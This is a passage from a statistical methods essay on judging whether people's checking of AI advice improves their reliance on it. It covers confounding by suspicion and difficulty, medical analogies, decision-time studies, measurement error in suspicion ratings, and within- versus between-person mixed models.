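| Checked, check works half the time | 81.4% | 74.2% | 1.54 | 0.12 |

When the check does nothing, discrimination is nearly the same on checked and unchecked trials, but the bias shifts from accepting to rejecting. When the check works half the time, discrimination is much higher on checked trials. This can't be seen from the signs of the two differences alone, because RAIR is still one point lower on checked trials. Opposite signs therefore show that people were more inclined to reject, but they don't rule out a real benefit, so the size of the differences also matters.

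Across their ten data sets, Berger and colleagues found that people adopted correct advice that contradicted them 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43 and a $c$ of about 0.63, which means that people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong and strongly inclined to keep their own answer.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the same two problems without using the normal curve. It compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who accepts the same share of AI recommendations but always picks the best ones. Because the share is the same, any shortfall against this ideal comes from accepting advice at the wrong times.

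Opposite signs can also arise without confounding, when something really does change people's decisions but makes them reject both right and wrong advice more often. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared several roles for an AI. When it played devil's advocate, people relied less on wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones. When the AI's performance was low, an "analyzer" role reduced both errors, as one would expect if people were judging the predictions better.

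Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tried to create suspicion directly. They had 131 people classify images, first alone and later with mock AI advice. They told a randomly chosen group to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice. This group benefited slightly less from right advice than the others did. Wrong advice may also have harmed them slightly less, but that difference could easily have been chance. The two groups switched to the AI's answer at almost the same rate. If the instruction did anything, it seems to have made people a little warier but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

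The correlations in the same study were much larger than the effect of the instruction. People who reported more trust gained more from right advice (r = 0.38) and did worse with wrong advice (r = −0.39). People who reported more distrust gained less from right advice (r = −0.26) and did better with wrong advice (r = 0.32). If distrustful people also check more, then in a comparison that ignored distrust, checking would appear to protect people from wrong advice and make them gain less from right advice.

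### Where the diagnostic fails

The diagnostic can't distinguish a check that does nothing from one that only strengthens the person's own view. Someone who searches for evidence that they were right will often find some, and may then keep an answer they would otherwise have given up. Suppose people in the example chose trials to check at random, so that suspicion couldn't confound the comparison. Without checks, RSR would be 50% and RAIR 65%. If a check persuaded a quarter of those who would have followed the AI to keep their own answer, RSR would rise to 62.5% and RAIR would fall to 48.8%. These changes have opposite signs, as the differences did for the useless check, even though this check changed people's decisions.

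People look for support for what they already believe. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2022), people judged which of two patches contained more dots, with no AI involved. They then had four seconds to look at the patches again, dividing the time as they liked, before choosing a second time. They looked longer at the patch they had first chosen, especially when they were confident. The more of that time they spent on it, the less likely they were to change their minds.

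In a second experiment, the same people viewed the patches freely in one session, while in another the experimenters decided how long each patch appeared. Viewing time was linked to sticking with the first choice only when people controlled the viewing. Kaanders and colleagues conclude that actively choosing what to look at plays a critical part in maintaining beliefs. Reverse causation also fits the result, since people who were committed to their first choice may have looked at it more and kept it without the looking having any influence. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because when the experimenters controlled the viewing, people's commitment could no longer affect it. In both experiments, people were more accurate on the second choice than on the first, so a biased search can still provide useful information.

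Gains on both measures can also be misleading. Suppose half the questions are easy, meaning that people can usually recognise the right answer once they have seen both their own and the AI's. People end up right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, whether or not they check and whether the AI was right or wrong. They check 60% of the easy questions, because a source is quick to find, and 20% of the hard ones. They will be right on 80% of checked trials and 63% of unchecked ones. Checking therefore appears to raise both RSR and RAIR by almost 17 points, although it has no effect. Discrimination, $d'$, would also appear to rise, so using signal detection theory does not avoid the problem.

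If people instead check the hard questions more, both measures will be lower on checked trials, and a useful check may look harmful. Difficulty and suspicion can also act together. Suspicion raises RSR and lowers RAIR, while difficulty moves both in the same direction, so whether each measure is higher or lower on checked trials depends on which influence is stronger.

Even the signs are uncertain when there are few trials. The invented person in the first section had eight RSR trials. Splitting them into checked and unchecked trials would leave so few in each group that a single decision could reverse the sign.

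### Confounding by indication in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem confounding by indication. It occurs when the reason for giving a treatment, such as the severity of an illness, also affects the outcome. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, gives the example of insulin. Doctors often prescribe it in the later stages of diabetes, when the risk of a heart attack is already higher, so insulin can appear to cause heart attacks. When people check AI output, their suspicion corresponds to the severity of the illness, and the check corresponds to the prescription.

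The review *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a case that looks more like strict reverse causation. In a preliminary analysis of Finnish patients, men who took diuretics were 2.6 times as likely to die of prostate cancer as men who did not. The link was strongest for men who took low doses for a year or less before the end of follow-up. If the drugs caused the deaths, larger doses and longer use would probably be more dangerous. The pattern makes more sense if doctors prescribed diuretics to men who were already dying.

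Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of a treatment for intensive-care patients in *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care*. The treatment multiplied the odds of death by 0.6, which would lower a typical patient's risk from 35% to 24%. In one set of simulations, doctors gave it to 30% of low-risk patients and 60% of high-risk patients. A simple comparison of treated and untreated patients then gave an odds ratio of 1.0, as if the treatment had no effect. When doctors gave it to 15% of low-risk and 85% of high-risk patients, the odds ratio was 1.6, as if the treatment increased the risk of death. The second pair of rates is close to the 80% and 20% in the checking example.

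Confounding by indication typically makes treatments look worse than they are, because severe illness makes both treatment and a bad outcome more likely. Suspicion has the same effect on checking only when the AI is right, because doubt then leads people away from the correct answer and hides the gain in RAIR. When the AI is wrong, doubt leads people towards the correct answer, which makes checking look better than it is and exaggerates the gain in RSR.

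Researchers often try to remove confounding by comparing patients of similar severity. The same method would work in the checking example if they measured suspicion perfectly, because people keep their answer on 70% of high-suspicion trials with or without a check. But suppose the measure puts one trial in five in the wrong group. Among wrong-advice trials recorded as high suspicion, people keep their answer on 68% of those they checked and 50% of those they didn't. Among those recorded as low suspicion, the figures are 50% and 24%. The false difference, originally 29 points, only falls to 18 in the high-suspicion group and 26 in the low-suspicion group.

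Sjoding and colleagues found the same weakness in their simulations. They tested a treatment that had no effect on deaths, and adjusted for severity of illness using scores of varying accuracy. When confounding was mild and the score ranked a patient who died above one who survived 70% of the time, about half of the simulated studies with 1,000 patients still showed statistically significant harm. With 10,000 patients, the share approached 100%, because a larger sample makes a biased estimate more precise without reducing the bias.

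The severity of a patient's illness can be partly measured with blood tests and vital signs. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a set of guidelines for drug research, explains that measuring it may still not be enough, because doctors choose treatments according to what they expect to happen to the patient, and that expectation is one professional's private judgement of one case. Suspicion of an AI answer is just as private and may last only a few seconds, which is why randomising the push to check is so valuable.

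When medical researchers can't randomise, they can compare patients taking two different drugs for the same condition, instead of treated and untreated patients. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists this "active-comparator" design among the ways to reduce confounding by indication. A study of checking could compare people who opened a source that answered their question with people who opened one that turned out to be useless. Doubt probably prompted both searches, so a difference between the two groups' decisions would be better evidence that the information mattered. The comparison would still fail if people who knew more about the subject, or who had been less sure of their own answer, were better at choosing sources.

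## Comparing trials within the same person

People differ in how sceptical they are and how much they know about the subject. Researchers can keep these differences from distorting the apparent effect of checking by testing whether each person decides better on the trials they check than on the ones they don't.

Comparing trials within the same person works when suspicion is a matter of temperament, as the invented data on the useless check can illustrate. Suppose 60 out of 100 people doubted everything the AI told them and 40 doubted nothing, and each person had the same number of wrong-advice trials. The doubters checked 80% of these trials and kept their own answer on 70%, while the trusting people checked 20% and kept their answer on 20%. Pooling everyone's trials would give the same false gap of 29.2 points in RSR as before. But each doubter kept their answer on 70% of trials with or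 without a check, and each trusting person on 20%, so the gap within every person is zero, which is correct because the check was useless.

Now suppose the 100 people are all alike, and each doubts 60% of the wrong answers and believes the rest. When they doubt an answer, they check it more often and also keep their own answer more often. The gap within each person is now the full 29.2 points.

A within-person comparison removes the influence of whatever stays the same for a person throughout the study, such as skill, general trust in AI and a habit of checking everything. It does not remove the influence of suspicion of a particular answer, the difficulty of a particular question or changes over the session. If people get faster with practice and also start deferring to the AI, quick decisions will be correlated with deference even if neither causes the other.

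### A model for single trials

Researchers seldom have enough qualifying trials to calculate a separate gap for each person. A mixed logistic model uses everyone's trials at once while allowing people and items to differ:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{pi}=1)}{1-P(Y_{pi}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1E_{pi}+u_p+v_i$$

$Y_{pi}$ is 1 if person $p$ ended with the right answer on item $i$, and $E_{pi}$ is the effort they spent on it. The person effect $u_p$ raises or lowers the odds of success on all of that person's trials, and the item effect $v_i$ does the same for everyone who sees that item. Researchers usually report the slope $\beta_1$ as an odds ratio, $e^{\beta_1}$, the factor by which the odds of success change when effort rises by one unit.

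Researchers fit the model separately to qualifying trials where the AI was right and to those where it was wrong. Suspicion has opposite effects on the two kinds of trial, and these could cancel in a single slope for all trials, as they do in overall accuracy.

The item effect accounts for difficulty only to the extent that people share it. A question about dolphins is easier for a marine biologist than for most people, and a single value for the question can't represent that difference. Suspicion can also differ between people. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish doubt about a whole category of content, such as citations or medical advice, from doubt provoked by something in the response itself, such as a conflict with what the reader already knows. An item effect can absorb some of the first kind if most people share it. Doubt that comes from one reader's knowledge is specific to that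 person and item, so neither $u_p$ nor $v_i$ accounts for it.

The standard version of the model also assumes that $u_p$ and $v_i$ are unrelated to effort. If hard items take everyone longer, that assumption is false, and $\beta_1$ partly reflects item difficulty. Similarly, if some people are slow on every trial, $\beta_1$ partly reflects differences between people unless researchers separate those from changes in effort within each person.

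### Decision time and stakes

In *Raising the Stakes*, David Johnson fitted a model of this type with decision time as the measure of effort. Participants looked for an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of the listed symptoms. Participants diagnosed 40 images alone, which supplied their first answers, then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order with an AI diagnosis beside each. The AI was wrong on 12. Johnson recruited 60 people and excluded seven for low engagement and one for corrupted data, which left 52.

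Johnson randomised the stakes. The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that their £1.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. The 28 people in the raised-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and that their £4.50 bonus would shrink if their accuracy fell below 90%. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

With AI support, the raised-stakes group took longer over each decision (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) and had a higher rate of over-reliance, defined as the share of wrong final diagnoses among the images the AI got wrong, regardless of the person's first answer. The groups differed only by chance and by the stakes, so these two results are good evidence that the stakes had an effect. Accuracy and trust did not differ significantly. It's less clear how the stakes changed people's thinking, since both groups gave the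 task a median importance of 5 out of 5.

To relate time to reliance, Johnson added the stakes and their interaction with time to the model:

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{pi}=1)}{1-P(Y_{pi}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_1T_{pi}+\beta_2H_p+\beta_3T_{pi}H_p+u_p+v_i$$

$T_{pi}$ is decision time in standard deviations, and $H_p$ is 1 for people in the raised-stakes group and 0 for the others. The slope for time is $\beta_1$ under low stakes and $\beta_1+\beta_3$ under raised stakes. Adding the coefficients is the same as multiplying their odds ratios.

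| | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Median RAIR (95% interval) | 0.61 (0.5 to 0.8) | 0.67 (0.5 to 0.7) |
| Median RSR (95% interval) | 0.42 (0.3 to 0.6) | 0.33 (0.3 to 0.3) |
| Odds ratio for correct AI reliance, per standard deviation of time | 0.58 | 0.58 × 1.45 = 0.84 |
| Odds ratio for correct self-reliance, per standard deviation of time | 3.09 | 3.09 × 0.32 = 0.99 |

The groups' RAIRs did not differ significantly (p = 0.51), and the difference in RSR was just short of significant (p = 0.054). The interval from 0.3 to 0.3 understates the uncertainty. Each person had at most 12 trials that could count towards RSR, so many people will have had the same score.

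If we treat the medians as the chances of success at an average decision time, an extra standard deviation of time in the low-stakes group was associated with a fall in correct AI reliance from 61% to about 48% and a rise in correct self-reliance from 42% to about 69%. The second association is very imprecise, since its 95% interval, converted to odds ratios, runs from 1.03 to 7.0.

Under raised stakes, time had almost no association with self-reliance, since the odds ratio was about 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32). A person with a 33% chance of keeping a right answer at an average decision time would still have had about a 33% chance after taking longer. The abstract instead describes "participants increasingly deferring to incorrect AI advice as decision time increased", which would require an odds ratio clearly below 1 in this group. Johnson found that the strong association in the low-stakes group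 was missing in the raised-stakes group. Raised stakes also led to longer decisions and more over-reliance on average, but this doesn't mean that people deferred on the decisions that took longer.

The paper gives no interval for the combined slope, so a moderate association in either direction remains possible. The interaction is better established, since the interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 0.78.

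Johnson suggests that people under pressure may defer to the AI when they can't validate their own judgement. Another possible explanation is that raised stakes changed how much effort people chose to make, regardless of how much each image demanded. Under low stakes, people may have slowed down mainly on images where they doubted the AI, so a long decision was a sign of doubt. People with more money at risk may have slowed down on every image, which would make time a poorer sign of doubt. Both odds ratios should then be closer to 1 under raised stakes. Both are, although the change for correct AI reliance (0.58 to 0.84) could easily be chance.

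The experiment is also limited as evidence about checking because participants had nothing to look up except a downloadable tutorial, so they presumably spent most of their time looking and thinking. Another limit is that their first answers came from a separate round. Someone who guesses at an image may well guess differently the second time, with or without an AI, and RSR counts a switch from right to wrong as deference. People probably guess most often on hard images that take longer, which would make long decisions look worse on both measures. Guessing can't explain the opposite signs in the low-stakes group, however.

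### What a slow decision means

Economists and psychologists have had a similar dispute about generosity. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who decided quickly gave more to a common pot than people who decided slowly, and concluded that cooperation is intuitive and selfishness calculated. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, objected that decision time also depends on how strongly a person prefers one option over another. People choose quickly when their preference is strong, whichever option it favors, and slowly when they are torn.

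To test this, they repeated the experiment with 175 people and varied the return from sharing. Each person was in a group of four and had 40 units to keep or share. For every unit someone shared, each member of the group received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, and each person made a decision at all three rates.

| Return to each member per unit shared | Average share given | Faster half gave | Slower half gave |
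|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

People who decided slowly were more generous when sharing paid badly and less generous when it paid well. At the middle rate, which was the original one, the difference was not significant. If people were slow because they were calculating their own advantage, the slower half should have given less at every rate. Instead, people took longer to make the less popular choice.

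Krajbich and colleagues found the same in an experiment where 25 people made 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds on average, and generous ones took 3.1. But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time, and the more often a person did so, the longer their generous choices took relative to their selfish ones. Once the analysis accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option to the other, selfish and generous choices took equally long.

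Rand later took a similar view. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) report seven studies. In the first three, very selfish and very cooperative decisions were both faster than intermediate ones. In later studies, making people feel more conflicted slowed their decisions. Encouraging them to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but did not change how conflicted they felt. So conflict and reflection are different, and long decision times were mainly a sign of conflict.

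This account may explain why the low-stakes group in *Raising the Stakes* took longer when they rejected the AI, but it doesn't explain why the raised-stakes group differed. The low-stakes group followed the AI on a median of 61% of qualifying trials when it was right and 58% when it was wrong, so keeping their own answer was the less common choice and should have been slower. The raised-stakes group followed the AI even more often, at a median of about 67% in both cases. If conflict alone determined decision time, the link between long decisions and keeping one's own answer should have been at least as strong in that group, but it nearly disappeared.

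Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), in *Rethinking fast and slow*, replied to Krajbich and colleagues that decision times can still be informative, because conflict can cause people to think. In one problem from an experiment they cite, nearly everyone in a group is a nurse, but the description of one member, Paul, sounds like that of a doctor. When the numbers and the description conflicted, people took about five seconds longer to give the answer that fitted the description. They also cite findings that people reason longer when their first response feels less right.

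On this view, a slow decision may involve real thought, but doubt came first, just as suspicion comes before a check. The same question remains about whether the extra work improved the decision. Pennycook and colleagues put most weight on experiments that manipulate conflict. A study of AI advice could manipulate conflict by telling people that the AI is right 55% of the time in one session and 95% in another. If the slower choice changes from following the advice at 55% to rejecting it at 95%, decision time mostly measures how torn people are.

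### Measuring suspicion before the check

Researchers who can measure suspicion on each trial can adjust for it by comparing checked and unchecked trials on which people were equally suspicious. In the example with the useless check, when people doubted the wrong advice, they kept their answer on 336 of 480 checked trials and 84 of 120 unchecked trials, or 70% of each. When they didn't doubt it, they kept their answer on 16 of 80 checked trials and 64 of 320 unchecked trials, or 20% of each. If suspicion is measured perfectly, the adjustment removes the whole false gap of 29.2 points between checked and unchecked trials.

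Researchers have to collect the rating after the person sees the advice and before any check, because adjusting for a rating that reflects what the check found removes part of the effect they want to estimate.

In the version of the example where a check reveals the truth half the time, checking on wrong-advice trials raises the chance of keeping a right answer from 70% to 85% when suspicion is high, and from 20% to 60% when it is low. Since suspicion is high on 60% of these trials, the average effect is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 40 = 25 percentage points. A researcher who adjusted for suspicion measured before the check would get this estimate.

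Now suppose people rate their suspicion after checking, and everyone who has just learned that the AI is wrong gives a high rating. The 520 checked trials with a high rating now include 40 on which people were not suspicious until the check succeeded. People keep their answer on 448 of the 520, or 86.15%, compared with 70% of the unchecked trials with a high rating. The check failed on all 40 checked trials that still have a low rating, and people keep their answer on 20% of them, the same as on unchecked trials with a low rating. Weighting the two gaps by the number of trials gives 0.64 × 16.15 + 0.36 × 0 = 10.3 points, so using the late rating understates the benefit by more than half.

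Confidence ratings change as people see more of the AI's output. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages and rated their confidence at each one. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 at the start, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. A researcher who used only the final rating would therefore be measuring the explanation's effect as well as people's earlier confidence.

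The same experiment suggests that people's confidence in their first answer can partly substitute for a measure of suspicion. For each extra point of confidence, people had 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted their own (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.45 to 0.75). People rate their confidence before they see any advice, so checking that advice can't have influenced the rating. But the rating can't capture doubt caused by the advice, for example when a chatbot gives a reference that looks made up.

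*Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the trust people report at the end of one problem to predict whether they accept the AI's recommendation on the next. This also puts the rating before the decision, and it tracks changes in trust over the session, which a single questionnaire at the start would miss. But the rating still measures trust in the AI in general, so two people with the same trust after the fifth problem may react very differently to the AI's answer on the sixth.

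Many studies don't measure suspicion. Blanchard and colleagues observe that researchers often infer a change in skepticism from a change in reliance. Researchers who do this can't adjust for suspicion, because they are using the same measurement for the confounder and the outcome.

### Errors in measuring suspicion

Even a well-timed rating will be wrong on some trials. When the measure put one trial in five in the wrong suspicion group, false gaps of about 18 and 26 points remained for the useless check. The table shows the underlying counts. For example, of the 480 wrong-advice trials that people doubted and checked, the measure puts 384 in the high-suspicion group and 96 in the low-suspicion group.

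| Recorded suspicion | Checked | Trials | Kept own answer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | yes | 384 + 16 = 400 | 272 | 68.0% |
| high | no | 96 + 64 = 160 | 80 | 50.0% |
| low | yes | 96 + 64 = 160 | 80 | 50.0% |
| low | no | 24 + 256 = 280 | 68 | 24.3% |

Of the 1,000 trials, 560 are recorded as high suspicion and 440 as low, so the adjusted gap is

$$0.56\times18.0+0.44\times25.7=21.4\ \text{points}$$

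A measure that is wrong on 20% of trials removes only about a quarter of the false gap. An error rate of 10% would leave 13.7 points, and a rate of 5% would leave 7.9. On right-advice trials, the 20% error rate leaves 19.4 of the 26.7 points by which checking falsely appears to lower RAIR.

Adjusting for an imperfectly measured confounder doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2011), in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder*, prove that the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted one and the truth under three conditions. The confounder must have only two levels, errors in measuring it must be unrelated to the treatment and the outcome, and it must affect the outcome in the same direction with and without the treatment. The example meets all three, but real data on checking may not.

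A rating given after the check breaks the condition about errors, because the check and what it finds affect the rating. A five-point suspicion scale has too many levels for the proof to apply, and with more than two levels, adjustment can increase the bias. The condition about direction could fail for RAIR. A suspicious person is more likely than a trusting one to reject correct advice without a check, but may check so thoroughly that they end up following it more often than a trusting person who only glanced at a source. Ogburn and VanderWeele show that the condition about direction isn't necessary for estimating the effect of checking on the trials people chose to check (the effect on the treated).

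If researchers know how often the measure is wrong, they can undo the errors. In the table, people checked and kept their answer on 272 + 80 = 352 trials, of which the measure recorded 272 as high suspicion. Let $x$ be the number on which suspicion really was high. Then

$$0.8x+0.2(352-x)=272$$

which gives $x=336$, the true number. The same calculation recovers every row of the original data. The difficulty is finding out the error rate, since nobody can look up how suspicious a person really was for a few seconds. Asking twice would show how consistent the ratings are, but it would also interrupt people twice.

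A single question about suspicion may well be less reliable than the measure in this example. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. They had given the ratings a reliability of 0.40, which they consider fairly typical of a single question in psychology. This means that 40% of the variation in the ratings reflected the real temperature. Of 10,000 repetitions, 92% still found a false link after adjusting for the ratings. A scale of six such questions would have a reliability of about 0.8, but few people would answer six questions before every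 check.

Improving a measure of suspicion should be worthwhile even if it will never be very good. Westfall and Yarkoni also argue that false findings are most common when reliability is moderate, which would mean that improving a very poor measure could produce more of them. However, *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, a later analysis that lets the two measures differ in reliability, concludes that this pattern is an artefact.

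In logistic models, researchers often judge how much a variable confounded a result by how far the odds ratio moves when they add the variable. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* shows that the odds ratio can move even when there is no confounding. Suppose people check at random, so that suspicion doesn't confound the result, and a check triples the odds of keeping a right answer at both levels of suspicion. A check might then raise the chance of keeping a right answer from 70% to 87.5% when suspicion is high and from 20% to 42.9% when it is low. With 60% of trials at high suspicion, the overall chance rises from 50% to 69.6%, an odds ratio of 2.3. Adding suspicion to the model would move the odds ratio from 2.3 to 3, even though there was no confounding to remove. Differences in percentage points don't have this problem, so they are a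 better way to judge how much confounding an adjustment has removed.

### Whether asking about suspicion changes checking

Asking people to rate their suspicion may make them more suspicious. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people seldom consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to, and a rating scale under every AI answer is such a prompt. Participants might then check answers that they would otherwise have accepted.

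Asking people how confident they are can affect their decisions, at least when they give their confidence and their decision in the same response. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), students judged which of two squares contained more dots. In some blocks they chose between "left" and "right", and in others between "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right". They were right 79.2% of the time with the simple choice and 71.3% of the time with the combined one. When they rated their confidence separately after deciding, accuracy was 79.8% and they took no longer than usual. Earlier studies of ratings given after the decision found small gains in accuracy, small losses or no change.

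It is therefore safest to ask for a confidence rating after the decision, but a suspicion rating has to come before the check. One compromise is to ask for the suspicion rating on a separate screen, after the advice and before the search button appears, so that people don't rate the answer and decide whether to check it at the same time. Asking might still remind them to check, and a task with dots on a screen can't show how large the effect of asking would be in a task with a search engine.

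The wording of the rating question may matter too. Double and Birney (2019, *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*) found that the word "confident" changed people's performance, even in a question unrelated to the task. The effect disappeared when they rephrased the confidence rating without the word. By analogy, "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" may be a better question than "How suspicious are you of this answer?"

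Researchers can measure the effect of asking people to rate their suspicion by asking only a randomly chosen half of the participants. If that half opens more sources or takes longer, the difference is the effect of the question. Randomising people is safer than randomising trials, because someone who has rated their suspicion of five answers may go on doubting the sixth without being asked. If the two halves check equally often, the ratings probably reflect doubts people would have had anyway. If they don't, the adjusted results describe people who have been reminded that the AI may be wrong, and the unasked half shows how often people check without the reminder.

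## Comparing people who check more with people who check less

Researchers can also ask whether people who check more overall make better decisions overall. Doubts about particular answers affect this comparison less, because they tend to average out over a person's trials, while lasting differences between people, such as how much they trust AI, affect it more.

The correlation between checking and appropriate reliance across people can differ from the correlation across one person's trials, even in sign. For example, a person is more likely to have a heart attack while exercising, yet people who exercise more have a lower risk of heart attack. Similarly, people might do worse on the trials they check, because those are harder, while the people who check most do best overall.

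### How people who check more differ from others

Comparing people can detect real effects that comparing trials misses. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) points out that an effect may take longer to unfold than the study lasts. Someone who has checked a chatbot's references for months may have learned that it invents them, and may now reject them without looking. Their past checking helps them on unchecked trials too, so their checked trials may look no better than their unchecked ones. They might still do better than people who have never checked anything. But people who have checked for months also differ from others in trust, skill, motivation and past experience of AI errors, and those differences could explain the better performance.

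People with little trust in AI tend to check more and to reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. This makes people who check a lot look better on RSR and worse on RAIR. Skill and motivation are more likely to move both measures in the same direction. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 students 14 Python problems and a chatbot that made a wrong suggestion on six of them. Students who knew more about programming and students who enjoyed thinking about programming problems were better at following the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones (r = 0.37 for both traits).

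Students who said afterwards that they had considered the suggestions carefully also did better (r = 0.31). The care may have helped, but students who know more Python probably find it easier both to examine a suggestion and to judge it. Pitts and colleagues report each correlation separately, so their results don't show whether care made a difference among equally skilled students. Skill could also make checking look harmful, because if experts see no need to check and beginners check everything, the people who check least will make the best decisions.

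Past experience may be the hardest of these confounders to interpret. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. "Alignment debt" is their term for the extra work people must do when an AI system doesn't suit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. Of the 385 respondents whose problems they could classify, 130 complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources. Among those 130, 91.5% said they check AI output elsewhere, compared with 80.8% of the others.

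People with more kinds of problem also reported using more sources to check, from an average of 1.48 for people with one kind to 1.95 for those with three. The average was 3.50 for people with all four kinds, but there were only six of them. The overall correlation was weak (0.147). People with connection problems checked slightly less than others (80.7% against 87.2%). That difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense, since checking online needs a connection.

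If people check more because they meet more errors, checking can look harmful in data from everyday use. Suppose one person works in a language that the AI handles badly, and 40% of the answers they get are wrong. They check every answer and catch half the errors, so they end up wrong 20% of the time. Another person never checks, and only 10% of the answers they get are wrong, so they end up wrong 10% of the time. The person who checks has twice the error rate of the person who doesn't, even though checking halved it. An experiment that gives everyone the same mixture of right and wrong advice avoids this problem, but people who met many errors before the experiment may still be more inclined to reject whatever the AI tells them.

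The survey results could also arise because people who check more discover more errors. Oyemike and colleagues asked about problems and checking in the same questionnaire, so they can't tell which came first. The most common complaint in the group that checked more was missing sources or reasoning, which 19.0% of respondents mentioned, compared with 9.2% for wrong answers and 8.8% for misinformation. Some people may notice that an answer has no sources only when they try to check it.

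### When trust does all the work

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, trust alone determines how often each person checks and how often they keep their own answer. Half have low trust, check on 90% of trials, and keep their own answer on 70%. The other half have high trust, check on 10% of trials, and keep their own answer on 20%. Each person has ten trials with wrong advice and ten with right advice, and they are equally likely to keep their own answer whether or not they check and whether or not the AI is right.

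| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trials checked | 90% | 10% |
| RSR on checked trials | 70% | 20% |
| RSR on unchecked trials | 70% | 20% |
| RAIR on checked trials | 30% | 80% |
| RAIR on unchecked trials | 30% | 80% |

Checking has no effect on anyone's RSR or RAIR, but the people who check more have an RSR 50 points higher and a RAIR 50 points lower. A researcher who calculated one checking rate and one RSR for each person would find a very strong correlation between them, even though each person's RSR is the same whether or not they check.

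Pooling all the trials gives a result in between. On wrong-advice trials, people keep their answer on 65% of the trials they check (325 of 500) and 25% of the trials they don't (125 of 500). This gap of 40 percentage points reflects neither the difference between the two kinds of people nor what happens within any one person.

### Separating the two comparisons

Researchers can estimate both relations in one model by splitting checking effort into two predictors. One is the person's average effort, $\bar E_p$, and the other is how far their effort on this trial departs from that average:

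$$\log\frac{P(Y_{pi}=1)}{1-P(Y_{pi}=1)}=\beta_0+\beta_B\bar E_p+\beta_W(E_{pi}-\bar E_p)+u_p+v_i$$

The other terms are the same as in the earlier model for single trials. The between-person slope, $\beta_B$, describes whether people who check more on average decide better on average. The within-person slope, $\beta_W$, describes whether a person decides better on trials where they check more than usual. *Ordinal state‐trait regression for intensive longitudinal data* gives the linear version of this model and illustrates it with mental focus and happiness. Whether people who are more focused on average are happier on average is a separate question from whether a person is happier when they are more focused than usual.

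Each person's average effort should come from the same trials as the rest of the analysis. If a researcher studies only wrong-advice trials but averages effort over all trials, each person's departures from their average no longer sum to zero, and differences between people again affect the within-person slope.

A model with a single slope for effort assumes that the two slopes are equal. When they aren't, it mixes them. Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, sets out the rule for linear regression, which goes back to work by Mundlak in 1978:

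$$\beta_{\text{pooled}}=\eta^2\beta_B+(1-\eta^2)\beta_W$$

Here $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance in checking that lies between people. In the invented group, each person's checking rate is 40 points above or below the average of 50%. The variance between people is 0.4² = 0.16 and the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so $\eta^2$ is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. RSR is 50 points higher among the people who check 80 points more often, so the between-person slope is 62.5 points from never checking to always checking. The within-person slope is zero, so the pooled gap is 0.64 × 62.5 + 0.36 × 0 = 40 points.

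Now suppose a check raises everyone's chance of following right advice by 20 points. Low-trust people follow it on 50% of checked trials and 30% of unchecked ones, and high-trust people on 100% and 80%. The low-trust people, who check more, still have a lower RAIR overall (48% against 82%), so the between-person slope is −42.5 points. The pooled slope is 0.64 × (−42.5) + 0.36 × 20 = −20 points, which makes the check look harmful even though it helps everyone.

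The rule is exact only for ordinary linear regression. A logistic model with person effects and only one predictor for effort also mixes the two slopes, but with different weights that usually favour the within-person slope.

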